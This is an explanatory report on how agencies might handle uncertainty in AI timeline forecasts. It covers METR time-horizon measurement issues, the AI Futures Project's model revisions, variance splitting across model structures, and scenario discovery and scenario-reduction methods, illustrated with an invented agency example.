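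METR's series can't give a date if AI needs a new method, because the date then depends on when someone invents it. Kokotajlo raises the possibility of assuming a fixed chance each year that a new method appears. At 10 per cent a year the median wait is between six and seven years, and at 5 per cent it is between 13 and 14. METR's data provide no basis for choosing between these rates.

### How much the measurements can settle

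The starting point of 16 hours is itself uncertain. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the fitted curve has little to hold it in place at the top of the range. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 per cent. It then tried other defensible choices, mostly on Opus 4.6:

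- **Shape of the curve.** Reasonable alternatives lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.
- **Private tasks only.** Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks which happened to suit the model account for most of the drop.
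- **Errors in task length.** About 80 per cent of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true length. Correcting for such errors might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of this.

In one of METR's checks, changing the record so that Opus 4.6 passes every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at longer tasks.

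METR considers task selection a bigger source of error than any of these choices. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

A factor of two is one doubling, or four months at the current rate. The effect can be larger because several of the corrections fall mainly on the newest systems, and so change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Suppose the horizon appears to have doubled six times in 24 months, but the true latest figure is 40 per cent lower than the measured one. The real number of doublings is then about 5.3, and the doubling time is 4.6 months. Starting from 9.6 hours instead of 16, the 2,000-hour task is 35 months away, not 28. Measurement error alone therefore accounts for a seven-month delay,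 as large as the difference between the constant and the shrinking trend.

Outside critics have made related complaints. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 samples in the range between one and four hours, where the leading systems of 2025 lay. The samples' topics were public, so a company could unintentionally tune a model to them. METR has since enlarged the suite by 34 per cent. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but objects that the intervals are too wide to show it over shorter periods. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously more capable.

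This objection matters for the choice of structure. Consider two trends that start at 16 hours, one with a constant doubling time and one with a shrinking doubling time. In both, the first doubling takes four months. After a year, the shrinking trend is only about 30 per cent ahead. It is ahead by a factor of two after 17 months, when it is about four months from the 2,000-hour mark. Comparisons between systems may be somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the systems face the same tasks and some errors cancel. Even so, the data may not distinguish the two trends until most of the planning time has gone.

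### What happened when forecasters changed their models

The AI Futures Project has used two timelines models, one for the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 and another from December 2025. Comparing them shows how far a change of structure can move a date when the forecasters stay the same. With Lifland's median settings and doubling times that shrink as effective compute grows, the old model put a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder) in January 2027. The new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031.

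The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised parameters, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year |

The two-year item includes an error in the old model, which left out diminishing returns. An AI that doubled the pace of software research would therefore have doubled the growth of software efficiency for ever. The authors write that they had not realised they were assuming this. They also found a bug in how the old model interpolated the speed-up between present systems and the superhuman coder. Changes to the model's structure account for two to three of the five years, depending on how one counts the bug. The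 authors conclude that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

The old model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. This is a fair answer to readers who treat the scenario as a precise prediction, but it does not justify leaving out diminishing returns.

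Naam criticises the scenario's results more than its equations. He argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. If real work lagged the benchmark by a constant factor of ten, arrival would slip by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. A slower rate of growth would affect the forecast more, because the error would increase every month.

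The AI Futures Project had partly anticipated the complaint in August, when it gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and less to time horizons. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The AI Futures Project expects this trend to accelerate too, but says that the acceleration matters much less than it does for time horizons. Extrapolating uplift instead of time horizons therefore removes some of the dispute about model structure. However, estimates of uplift rely heavily on staff surveys, and Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate it.

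The project has also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report on Anthropic as showing that, by November, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This differs in direction from Naam's finding, but both may be accurate, since this one concerns research at Anthropic and Naam's concerns task lengths at OpenAI.

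Changing parameters has moved forecast dates just as far. Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with his original settings. With newer figures for computing power and software progress, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier. Kokotajlo's median also changed in April 2026 because of new data and revised parameters.

The effects of structure and parameters also depend on each other. In December 2025, replacing Kokotajlo's shrinking doubling times with constant ones moved his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Cutting the constant doubling time to about four months then brought the forecast back to 2030. An analyst testing the change in structure would have found a five-year effect at the slower rate and a much smaller one at the faster rate.

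### Splitting the variance

Variance gives a way to put a number on the claim that structure explains most of the disagreement. It is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, and it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between the structures' averages + average variance within structures.

The nine invented forecasts from the agency's list give these figures, with equal weight on each:

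| Model structure | Forecasts (years) | Average | Variance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Steady trend | 6, 9, 13 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| New method needed | 18, 25, 40 | 27.7 | 84.2 |

The three averages have a variance of 107.1, and the average variance within structures is 31.3. The total is 138.5, so 77 per cent of the variance lies between structures.

That percentage depends on the scale. Measured in years, the range from 18 to 40 counts for far more than the range from 2 to 5. The two ranges are similar in proportion, since the latest forecast in each is a little over twice the earliest. Taking logarithms of the years compares proportions, which raises the share between structures to about 87 per cent. Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, when timelines lengthen, the uncertainty spreads over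 more years in the late tail.

One very late forecast can change the share of variance that lies between structures. If the last forecast were 90 years instead of 40, the share would drop from 77 to 48 per cent when calculated in years, but only from 87 to 80 per cent in logarithms. If a forecast is "never", the share can't be calculated either way, because there is no finite number of years to use. The agency can avoid these problems by calculating the share for a yes-or-no question that matters to its plans. The share is 70 per cent for whether AI arrives before year 8, when plan B begins to work, and 57 per cent for whether it arrives before year 4, the only case in which plan C fails.

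The share of disagreement attributed to model structure also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. An analyst might decide that the accelerating and steady forecasts share a structure, because both assume that present methods suffice and they differ only in a rate. With two groups instead of three, the share is 73 per cent in years and 66 per cent in logarithms. Treating each of the nine forecasts as a separate structure would give 100 per cent. The AI Futures Model makes grouping a practical problem because it uses one set of equations for both accelerating and slowing progress.

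Weights have a similar effect. If the agency gave 80 per cent of the weight to the structure that needs a new method and 10 per cent to each of the others, the share measured in years would fall to 52 per cent, because most of the weight would be in one broad group. Any report of a percentage should state the scale, grouping and weights that produced it.

### What follows for real forecasts

In their chapter on the sources of disagreement, Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how much of the spread each of their three questions explains. The AI Futures Project's breakdown comes closer, but it explains a change in one group's forecast date, not the variance across many forecasters. Neither source supports a claim about what percentage of the disagreement about AI timelines is structural.

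Calculating such a figure from published forecasts would be difficult. A Metaculus median or a panel median comes without a mechanism, so an analyst can't assign it to a group. Individual forecasters also mix structures. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors and possible shortages of data. His 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to 2085, which is over three times as wide as the gap that remains between him and the panel, and some of that width reflects doubt about whether his model has the right form. Older forecasts were similarly broad. Forethought cites a 2023 summary by Epoch AI in which every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide. Comparing only the medians would leave out the uncertainty within each forecast and exaggerate the share of the disagreement that lies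 between structures.

An agency could produce a usable split by running several models itself. It would need to use the same target for all of them, give each a defensible range of parameters, and record each model's probability of arrival by the dates the agency's plans depend on. For forecasts based on judgement, it would have to ask forecasters which mechanism they have in mind and what date they would give if they were wrong about it. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar, calling for clarity on whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values.

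Without those answers, the evidence supports the claim for only some disagreements. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but in April their medians for the automated coder were two years apart because of their different parameters and personal adjustments. Among forecasters who extend a trend, a disagreement about the doubling time can matter more than one about the shape of the curve. The claim is much stronger for the dispute between people who expect present methods to suffice and people who expect them to stall, because changing the doubling time would not settle it. Some of the 17 years between Lifland and the panel probably comes from that dispute, but we cannot tell how much from the panel's median alone.

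## Selecting scenarios by where a plan fails

An agency can choose its scenarios without first deciding which model of AI progress is right. It can start from a plan, find the forecasts that would make the plan fail, and use those as its scenarios. RAND researchers developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making (RDM). Lempert (2025), one of its developers, describes its aim in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as better decisions rather than better predictions.

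RDM selects scenarios with a technique called scenario discovery. It searches a large set of futures for cases where a plan fails, an idea from Lempert and colleagues, and then looks for simple conditions that those cases share. As ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) explain in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, the technique starts from the outcomes and works back to the assumptions that produce them. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, accordingly treats a scenario as a vulnerability of a policy. In older scenario exercises, people instead invented a few futures and then worked out the consequences.

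### The steps

1. The agency proposes a plan and lists the uncertain factors that might affect it.
2. Analysts run the plan through a model many times, with a different combination of values for those factors each time.
3. They mark each run as a success or a failure by comparing its result with a threshold.
4. A search algorithm looks for simple conditions that contain many of the failures and few of the successes.
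5. The analysts put those conditions into words, as a scenario.
6. The agency revises the plan to do better in that scenario and repeats the steps.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of this kind, which continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy. They also compare the advantages and drawbacks of each revision, because a remedy's drawbacks are sometimes worse than the weakness it removes.

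Any simulation model will work for step 2, because the search uses only the model's inputs and results. Analysts often spread the runs evenly over the range of each input. If the model is slow, they can train a faster approximation of it, according to Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods. The guide also defines failure in step 3 in two ways, as missing a goal or as having a large regret. The agency in the example uses a goal, since it counts any score under 40 as a failure.

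### Coverage and density

Analysts judge a proposed scenario partly by two ratios:

coverage = failures inside the scenario ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the scenario ÷ all runs inside the scenario

Plan B, the large institution that takes eight years to build, fails if AI arrives in year 2, 3, 5 or 6. The accelerating structure produces the first three dates, and the steady trend produces the last.

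| Proposed scenario for plan B | Cases inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structure | 9 | 4 | 100% | 44% |
| Accelerating or steady trend | 6 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| Accelerating | 3 | 3 | 75% | 100% |

The scenario "progress accelerates" is easy to describe, and plan B fails in every case it contains, but it leaves out the failure in year 6. Adding the steady trend to the scenario brings in that failure, along with two cases (years 9 and 13) in which plan B scores 100. An agency should prefer the wider scenario if it wants to know when plan B is safe, because the plan never fails outside it. It may prefer the narrower scenario if it wants to repair the plan, because every case there needs the repair.

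Analysts describe a scenario by the model's inputs, here the structure and its parameter setting, so that officials can learn what might cause an early arrival. Describing it as "arrival before year 8" would give 100 per cent coverage and density, but would only repeat how long the institution takes to build.

The third criterion is ease of interpretation, which has no agreed formula. Analysts usually count the scenarios and the inputs that each one restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built around two or three uncertainties. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated the results of scenario discovery with behavioural experiments.

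### The Patient Rule Induction Method

An analyst can sort nine cases by eye. The lecture notes *Scenario discovery* (2025) point out that simple visual analysis can be effective on its own, and warn against letting the modelling replace judgement. But with thousands of runs and a dozen inputs, analysts need an algorithm. Most use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. RAND researchers adapted it to scenario discovery in 2008.

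PRIM searches for boxes, which are sets of limits on the inputs, such as "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4", an example from Bryant's slides. The search starts with a box that contains every run and shrinks it by *peeling*. For each input, the algorithm works out how density would change if it cut off the runs with the lowest values or those with the highest. It makes whichever cut improves density most, then repeats this on the remaining runs. A typical cut removes 5 or 10 per cent of the runs still in the box. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, which limits the damage from an unhelpful one.

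After peeling, the algorithm tries putting thin slices back at the edges of the box, a step called *pasting*. Later cuts along other inputs may have made an early cut unnecessary. The algorithm keeps a restored slice if it improves the box.

Each cut leaves a smaller box with its own coverage and density. Plotted together, the boxes form a trade-off curve that runs from full coverage and low density towards low coverage and high density. The analyst picks one box from this curve. Lempert (2020) stresses in his slides that the algorithm reports many alternative clusters and the user chooses among them. PRIM can then set aside the runs in the chosen box and search the rest for another.

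For plan B, PRIM would first remove the structure that needs a new method, raising density from 44 to 67 per cent, and then the steady trend, raising it to 100 per cent. The rows of the table above are therefore also the points on plan B's trade-off curve.

### An application to renewable energy

*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied the approach to water management in California. A 2010 study by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert is easier to follow in detail because Bryant shared the data. They tested a proposed requirement for renewable energy in the United States. Their data contain 882 model runs with nine uncertain inputs, and they flagged 89 runs as cases of interest, which are treated here as failures.

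*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software library that Kwakkel described, repeats the analysis. Each cut removes about 10 per cent of the runs left in the box.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Box that Bryant and Lempert preferred | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
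| The same box without its weakest condition | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |
| End of the search | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |

The last box in the search contains only failures, but it misses half of them and limits six inputs, which few people could keep in mind. The box with three conditions is easier to describe. It covers runs where the total supply of biomass is low or moderate, its fallback price is high, and demand responds weakly to price. About 11 per cent of the runs meet these conditions, and they include 76 per cent of the failures. Outside the box, fewer than 3 per cent of runs fail.

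The scenario leaves the other 21 failures, about a quarter of the total, unexplained. When PRIM searched the remaining 787 runs for another box, only 35 per cent of the runs in the best one were failures, well below the 80 per cent that the analysis required. (The tutorial calls the 35 per cent figure coverage, but 35.4 per cent of 21 is not a whole number, so it must be density.)

### Checking for conditions that arose by chance

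An algorithm that tries hundreds of cuts may find some that improve density only by luck. Analysts use two checks for this, one of which is the resampling test. It repeats the search on random parts of the data and counts how often each input appears among the conditions. In the energy case, the limits on biomass supply, demand and fallback price appeared in all ten repetitions. A limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel, made from woody plant material, appeared in nine. Two other inputs appeared in two repetitions each, and the remaining three never appeared.

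The other check is the quasi-p-value, which estimates how likely a condition is to improve the box by chance. Without the limit on cellulosic cost, the box has 95 runs, and 68 of them, or 71.6 per cent, are failures. Adding the limit leaves 87 runs, of which 67 are failures. At the 71.6 per cent rate, 87 runs drawn at random would include about 62 failures, and the probability of getting at least 67 is about 16 per cent. For each of the other three conditions, the probability is under one in 200,000.

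The two checks give different results for cellulosic cost, which was kept in nine of ten repetitions but adds too little density to rule out chance. The tutorial drops it, which seems right because keeping it would add a fourth condition to remember and raise density by only five percentage points. The check for chance gives only a "quasi" p-value because PRIM chose the limits for their effect on density, which makes lucky cuts look better than they should.

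Nine forecasts are also too few for this test to establish much. Plan B fails in four of the nine, so three independent draws at that rate would all be failures with probability (4/9)³, or about 9 per cent. A scenario containing three forecasts would therefore miss the usual 5 per cent standard even with a density of 100 per cent. In the example, the link between acceleration and failure comes from the plan's rules, and the count of cases adds little support.

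### Decision trees and slanted boundaries

Classification and Regression Trees (CART) is the main alternative to PRIM. It splits the runs into two groups at one value of one input, then splits each group again. At each step it chooses the split that most reduces the mixture of failures and successes. Gini impurity measures this mixture as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures in a group. It is zero when all the runs in a group have the same outcome and highest when half of them fail. The final groups are also boxes, and together they cover every run.

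CART is fully automatic, but it tends to make many splits. It chooses the best split available at each step, so it can miss a better combination of splits. In the energy data, the tree divides the runs into eight groups. The most useful group is defined by conditions on only demand and fallback price, and has 61 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. Adding the next best group raises coverage to 83 per cent and lowers density to 57 per cent.

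The tree never uses total biomass supply, which PRIM restricted in all ten repetitions, but uses cellulosic fuel yield, which PRIM restricted in only two. Both algorithms select demand and fallback price, so those are the most dependable parts of the scenario.

In *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2018) objects that PRIM only improves density and CART only reduces impurity, which leaves the analyst to consider coverage and interpretability afterwards. He proposes searching for good combinations of density, coverage and interpretability at once.

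A box also fits poorly when failure depends on a combination of inputs, as it often does with AI timelines. Suppose arrival takes n doublings of the time horizon and each doubling takes d months. Plan B then fails when n × d is less than 96 months. If d varies evenly from 4 to 16 months and n from 6 to 18, about 40 per cent of the combinations fail. The boundary between failure and success is a curve, so a box with straight sides can only approximate it.

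| Conditions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under 8 months | 68% | 81% |
| Doubling time under 10 months, fewer than 14 doublings | 70% | 84% |
| Doubling time under 8 months, fewer than 12 doublings | 42% | 100% |

The condition on doubling time alone does nearly as well as the two conditions in the second row. An agency that required a density of 100 per cent would leave more than half of the failures outside its scenario.

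Some newer algorithms can draw slanted boundaries. PCA-PRIM rotates the data before it searches for boxes, and oblique decision trees can choose a new angle at every split. Ter Horst and colleagues compared one oblique tree algorithm with PRIM and CART on eight artificial shapes designed to fit boxes badly, and it did not outperform them. Slanted rules are also harder for a committee to discuss than a rule like "doubling time under eight months". The example in their paper adds 0.6 times economic growth to 1.2 times investment risk, subtracts 0.4 times the fuel price and compares the result with 2.5.

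### A different scenario for each plan

The same calculation gives these results for all three of the agency's plans:

| Plan | Years in which it fails | Proposed scenario | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 18, 25, 40 | New method needed | 75% | 100% |
| A | | New method needed or steady trend | 100% | 67% |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Accelerating | 75% | 100% |
| B | | Accelerating or steady trend | 100% | 67% |
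| C | 2, 3 | Accelerating | 100% | 67% |
| C | | Accelerating, without the slowest setting | 100% | 100% |

Plan A fails if its emergency measures go out of date, so its scenario is a long wait for a new method. Plan B fails if it isn't built in time, so its scenario is acceleration. Plan C, the staged programme, fails only if acceleration is especially fast. Given the same nine forecasts, an agency that considered only plan A would prepare for late arrival, and one that considered only plan B would prepare for early arrival.

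The steady trend does not become a separate scenario, because each plan succeeds in at least two of the trend's three cases. Someone choosing futures to represent the range of opinion would probably include it. Analysts can also serve both aims by selecting failing cases that differ from one another.

Suppose the agency prefers plan B and uses its scenario to improve it, moving some of the institution's money into emergency measures. The revised plan scores 0 before year 3, 45 from year 3 until year 10, and 70 from then on, and it fails only in year 2. Its equal-weight average is 51.1, compared with 55.6 for the original. The agency has to decide whether avoiding three failures is worth losing 4.5 points of average performance, and whether the remaining failure justifies another revision. It should also look at year 9, where the revision lowers the score from 100 to 45. A search for scores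 under 40 would miss this large loss.

### Several outcomes and changes over time

Officials may not agree on a single definition of failure. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, object that existing methods require a threshold on one measure, even when decision-makers disagree about which objectives matter most. They propose a version that uses several measures. Other analysts have done a separate search for each measure, or grouped the model runs by their results and looked for the conditions that produced each group.

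The agency could group its forecasts by which plans fail:

| Years until arrival | Plans that fail |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 | B and C |
| 5, 6 | B |
| 9 | None |
| 13, 18, 25, 40 | A |

The forecasts of 5 and 6 years come from different model structures, but the same plans fail under both, so the agency can choose among these plans without deciding which structure is right. The forecasts of 3 and 5 years come from the same structure with different parameters, but plan C fails under one and succeeds under the other. A disagreement about structure can therefore matter less to a decision than a disagreement about parameters.

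Most searches use only the result at the end of each run. In *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*, a study of the future of copper, Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt instead group runs whose curves have similar shapes over time, then search for the input conditions associated with each group. This could matter for AI because two models may both forecast arrival in year 9, one after steady improvement and the other after seven quiet years and a sudden jump. Plan B scores 100 in both, but a programme that expands as AI improves might get no useful warning in the second.

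### What the scenarios depend on

The ranges that analysts choose for the inputs can change density a great deal. In the example with doubling times, 81 per cent of the combinations with a doubling time under 8 months were failures. Raising the maximum number of required doublings from 18 to 30 lowers that figure to 44 per cent and barely changes coverage, even though the plan and the evidence about AI stay the same. Density is the probability that the plan fails in the scenario only if the analyst samples or weights the runs according to their probability. Bryant listed the relationship between sampling and the significance of a scenario among the topics that needed more theoretical work.

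The threshold can matter just as much. Plan A scores either 50 or 20, so it fails in four cases with a threshold of 40, in all nine with a threshold of 60, and in none with a threshold of 15. Only the threshold of 40 gives the algorithm both failures and successes to separate. Plan B fails in the same cases under all three thresholds because it scores either 0 or 100. Defining failure by regret can also change the result. If a regret of more than 40 counts as failure, plan C fails in years 2, 3 and 9. Year 9 counts because plan B would have scored 50 points more. "Accelerating" then has a coverage and density of 67 per cent for plan C.

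The scenarios also depend on how the plan was chosen. Eker and Kwakkel note that in the original version of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making, analysts used a computer to generate candidate plans for a single reference scenario. If the agency's reference were arrival in year 9, plan B would score best, and analysts would then identify acceleration as its weakness. Starting from arrival in year 3 would favour plan A and lead to the opposite scenario. Searching for the failures of several quite different plans reduces this problem but produces more scenarios.

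The most serious limit for AI timelines is that the search cannot find a mechanism the models leave out. If the agency had collected no forecasts from the accelerating structure, plan C would have succeeded in all six remaining cases, so the agency would have found no weakness in it. The AI Futures Project's first timelines model left out diminishing returns to research, so no search of its runs could have found a scenario in which diminishing returns slow progress. More simulations would not have helped, and switching between model structures, as Kwakkel does, would have helped only if someone had already thought of the missing mechanism.

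### How far the method has got in AI policy

No RDM study of AI timelines appears to have been completed. Supporters of the method have proposed it for AI governance, and one of them wrote in 2026 that they knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling in the field. That supporter proposed software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, and possibly a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. The futures would cover much more than arrival dates, including a blockade of Taiwan, the fate of its chip factories and the stockpiles that governments had built up beforehand. The supporter also warned that if many think tanks relied on the same basic model, they might all overlook the same failures.

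An earlier outline, which its author calls very rough and preliminary, suggests simulating AI developers, users and regulators as separate agents to study policies on topics such as fairness or existential risk. These proposals describe how a study might work but do not provide scenarios that a planner could use.

The published timeline models can generate thousands of arrival dates, but such a study also needs estimates of how well a new institution or a package of emergency measures would work on each date, which the models do not provide. The agency's example uses invented scoring rules instead. A department could start more simply by asking officials to score each plan for a handful of arrival dates, and then searching the timeline models for the assumptions that lead to the dates with failing scores. The scores would be rough, but the department could see which ones determine its scenarios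 and examine those more carefully.

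## Selecting scenarios that represent or span the forecasts

An agency that has not drafted a plan cannot search for the forecasts under which it fails, but it can still pick a few forecasts to represent the whole ensemble. It may want a small weighted set that gives roughly the same averages as the full distribution, for instance to estimate what a programme will cost by the time AI arrives. Or it may want scenarios that lie far apart, so that it can test any later plan against early, middling and late arrival, however likely each is. Only the first aim requires probabilities, so a set that suits one is often poor for the other.

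### Three points from a distribution

The quickest way to keep the shape of a distribution is a three-point approximation. The agency takes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, written P10, P50 and P90, and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its estimate of the mean is then

mean ≈ 0.3 × P10 + 0.4 × P50 + 0.3 × P90.

P10 represents the lowest 30 per cent of outcomes and is close to their average, so it gets a weight of 0.3, even though only 10 per cent of the probability lies below it. For a normal distribution, the three points reproduce the mean exactly and keep over 98 per cent of the variance.

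AI timeline forecasts usually have a long right tail instead. Ord's percentiles for transformative AI are 3, 12 and 100 years, which give a mean of 35.7 years under the approximation, compared with about 48 years for the stretched curve through the same three points. Most of the shortfall comes from the latest 30 per cent of outcomes, which begin at about 29 years and average about 137, while the approximation puts all of them at 100. The approximation understates the standard deviation even more, giving 42 years instead of about 179. The error is much smaller when the tail is moderate. For the plain lognormal curve, which reaches 90 per cent after 48 years, the approximation gives a mean of 20.1 years, compared with a true mean of 21.5.

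If a programme costs the same amount every year until AI arrives, leaving out the tail would make its estimated cost about a quarter too low. The omission would not affect the results for the agency's three plans, because none of their scores changes after year 10.

The approximation fails for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel because the panel's forecast has no date at the 90th percentile, given a 20 per cent chance of no agreement on AGI before 2100. The agency can apply the three weights to the other 80 per cent and add a fourth scenario for this 20 per cent, which gives weights of 0.24, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20.

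The approximation works better on a smooth curve from one forecaster than on a handful of dates from several. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the agency's nine forecasts are 2, 9 and 40 years, which gives a weighted mean of 16.2 years, compared with a true mean of 13.4. The approximation is too high this time because it gives the 40-year forecast a weight of 0.3, when only one forecast in nine is that late. The approximation also handles only one quantity at a time. If each future has an arrival date, an adoption lag and a level of regulation, the futures have no single order from which to pick the 10th percentile.

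### Moving probability to the nearest survivor

Stochastic programming is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best decision when uncertain quantities follow known probabilities. An electricity company, for example, may schedule its power stations against thousands of possible patterns of demand, and the calculation slows down as the number of patterns grows. Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, therefore looked for the smaller weighted set that lies closest to the original distribution. Their method comes down to this:

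1. Fix the number of scenarios to keep, and take one possible subset of that size.
2. Match each dropped scenario with its nearest survivor, and give the survivor its probability.
3. Multiply the probability of each dropped scenario by the distance it moved, and add up the results.
4. Repeat for other subsets, and keep the one with the smallest total.

If scenario i has probability pᵢ and value yᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

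total = Σ pᵢ × (distance from yᵢ to the nearest kept scenario).

Scenarios that are kept move no distance, so they add nothing to the total. Mathematicians call this total the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a transport problem, in which the distance is the smallest total that can result from moving all the probability from the old locations to the new ones.

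For the agency's nine forecasts, each with a probability of one ninth, the best three to keep are 5, 18 and 40 years.

| Kept forecast | Forecasts it stands for | Weight | Total years moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 5/9 | 10 |
| 18 | 13, 18, 25 | 3/9 | 12 |
| 40 | 40 | 1/9 | 0 |

The nine forecasts move a total of 22 years, or 2.4 years each on average. The mean falls from 13.4 years to 13.2, and the standard deviation falls from 11.8 years to 11.2. The reduced set keeps the shape of the distribution much better than the three-point approximation does.

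The earliest scenario is now year 5, though. The method drops the 2-year forecast because moving it to year 5 shifts it by only three years, and keeps the 40-year forecast because its nearest neighbour is 15 years away. A government might reasonably care more about the difference between two years and five than about the difference between 25 and 40. If the agency measures distance between the logarithms of the years, several sets tie for best, including 3, 6 and 18 years with weights of 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. That set has two early scenarios, and its 18-year scenario also represents the 40-year forecast.

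The case for minimising distance rests on a guarantee. Suppose a plan's score never changes by more than L points when arrival moves by one year. Then the plan's average score on the reduced set differs from its true average by at most

L × average distance moved.

With L at 2 and a distance of 2.4 years, the error is under five points. Dupačová and colleagues prove a more general version for convex problems, which also limits how far the best decision can shift. The agency's scoring rules do not meet the condition. Moving the 9-year forecast to year 5 cuts plan B's score from 100 points to zero, because its institution takes eight years to build. Many real policies have a similar jump in value, because a law or a building is of little use until it is complete.

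When Dupačová and colleagues reduced a set of branching scenarios for electricity demand, they kept about 90 per cent relative accuracy with half the scenarios and about 50 per cent with fewer than 2 per cent of them. But electricity demand follows daily and seasonal patterns, so many of the scenarios were probably nearly identical. An ensemble of timelines from rival models may lose more accuracy when reduced this way.

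### Finding the best subset

Nine forecasts contain only 84 sets of three, so a computer can quickly check them all. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues report that standard software can find the exact answer for up to roughly 1,000 scenarios, and that most people with larger problems use a greedy method, which makes the best single choice at each step and never revises it. Dupačová and colleagues developed two greedy methods, forward selection and backward reduction. Forward selection starts with no scenarios and adds one at a time, while backward reduction starts with all of them and deletes one at a time. Forward selection gave them slightly better results but took more computing time.

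Forward selection does badly on the agency's list. It first picks 9 years, the median, then adds 25 and then 40, for an average distance of 3.4 years. This is about 40 per cent worse than the best set, and it leaves the agency without any scenario before year 9. Backward reduction can reach the best set, depending on how it breaks ties. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues prove that the greedy method is not guaranteed to come within any fixed multiple of the best possible distance. They borrow algorithms from cluster analysis that do have such a guarantee, and suggest using the greedy answer as the starting point for these algorithms.

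They also examine whether it helps to invent new scenarios instead of choosing among the existing ones. Compared with the best invented scenarios, choosing existing ones at most doubles the distance if the agency measures plain distance. If it measures squared distance and takes the root of the average, the result is larger by a factor of at most 1.41. Here the agency would gain almost nothing by inventing scenarios. With squared distances, the best ones would be 5, 18⅔ and 40 years. No forecaster predicted an arrival after 18⅔ years, while the 18-year forecast comes with a model and reasons that staff can build a story on.

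A more worrying result in the same paper concerns ensembles that describe each future by many features. Suppose that all n scenarios lie within a distance of 1 from a central point. One scenario at the centre would then be within 1 of all of them. With the best choice of m scenarios, the root-mean-square distance can still be as large as

√((n − m) ÷ (n − 1)).

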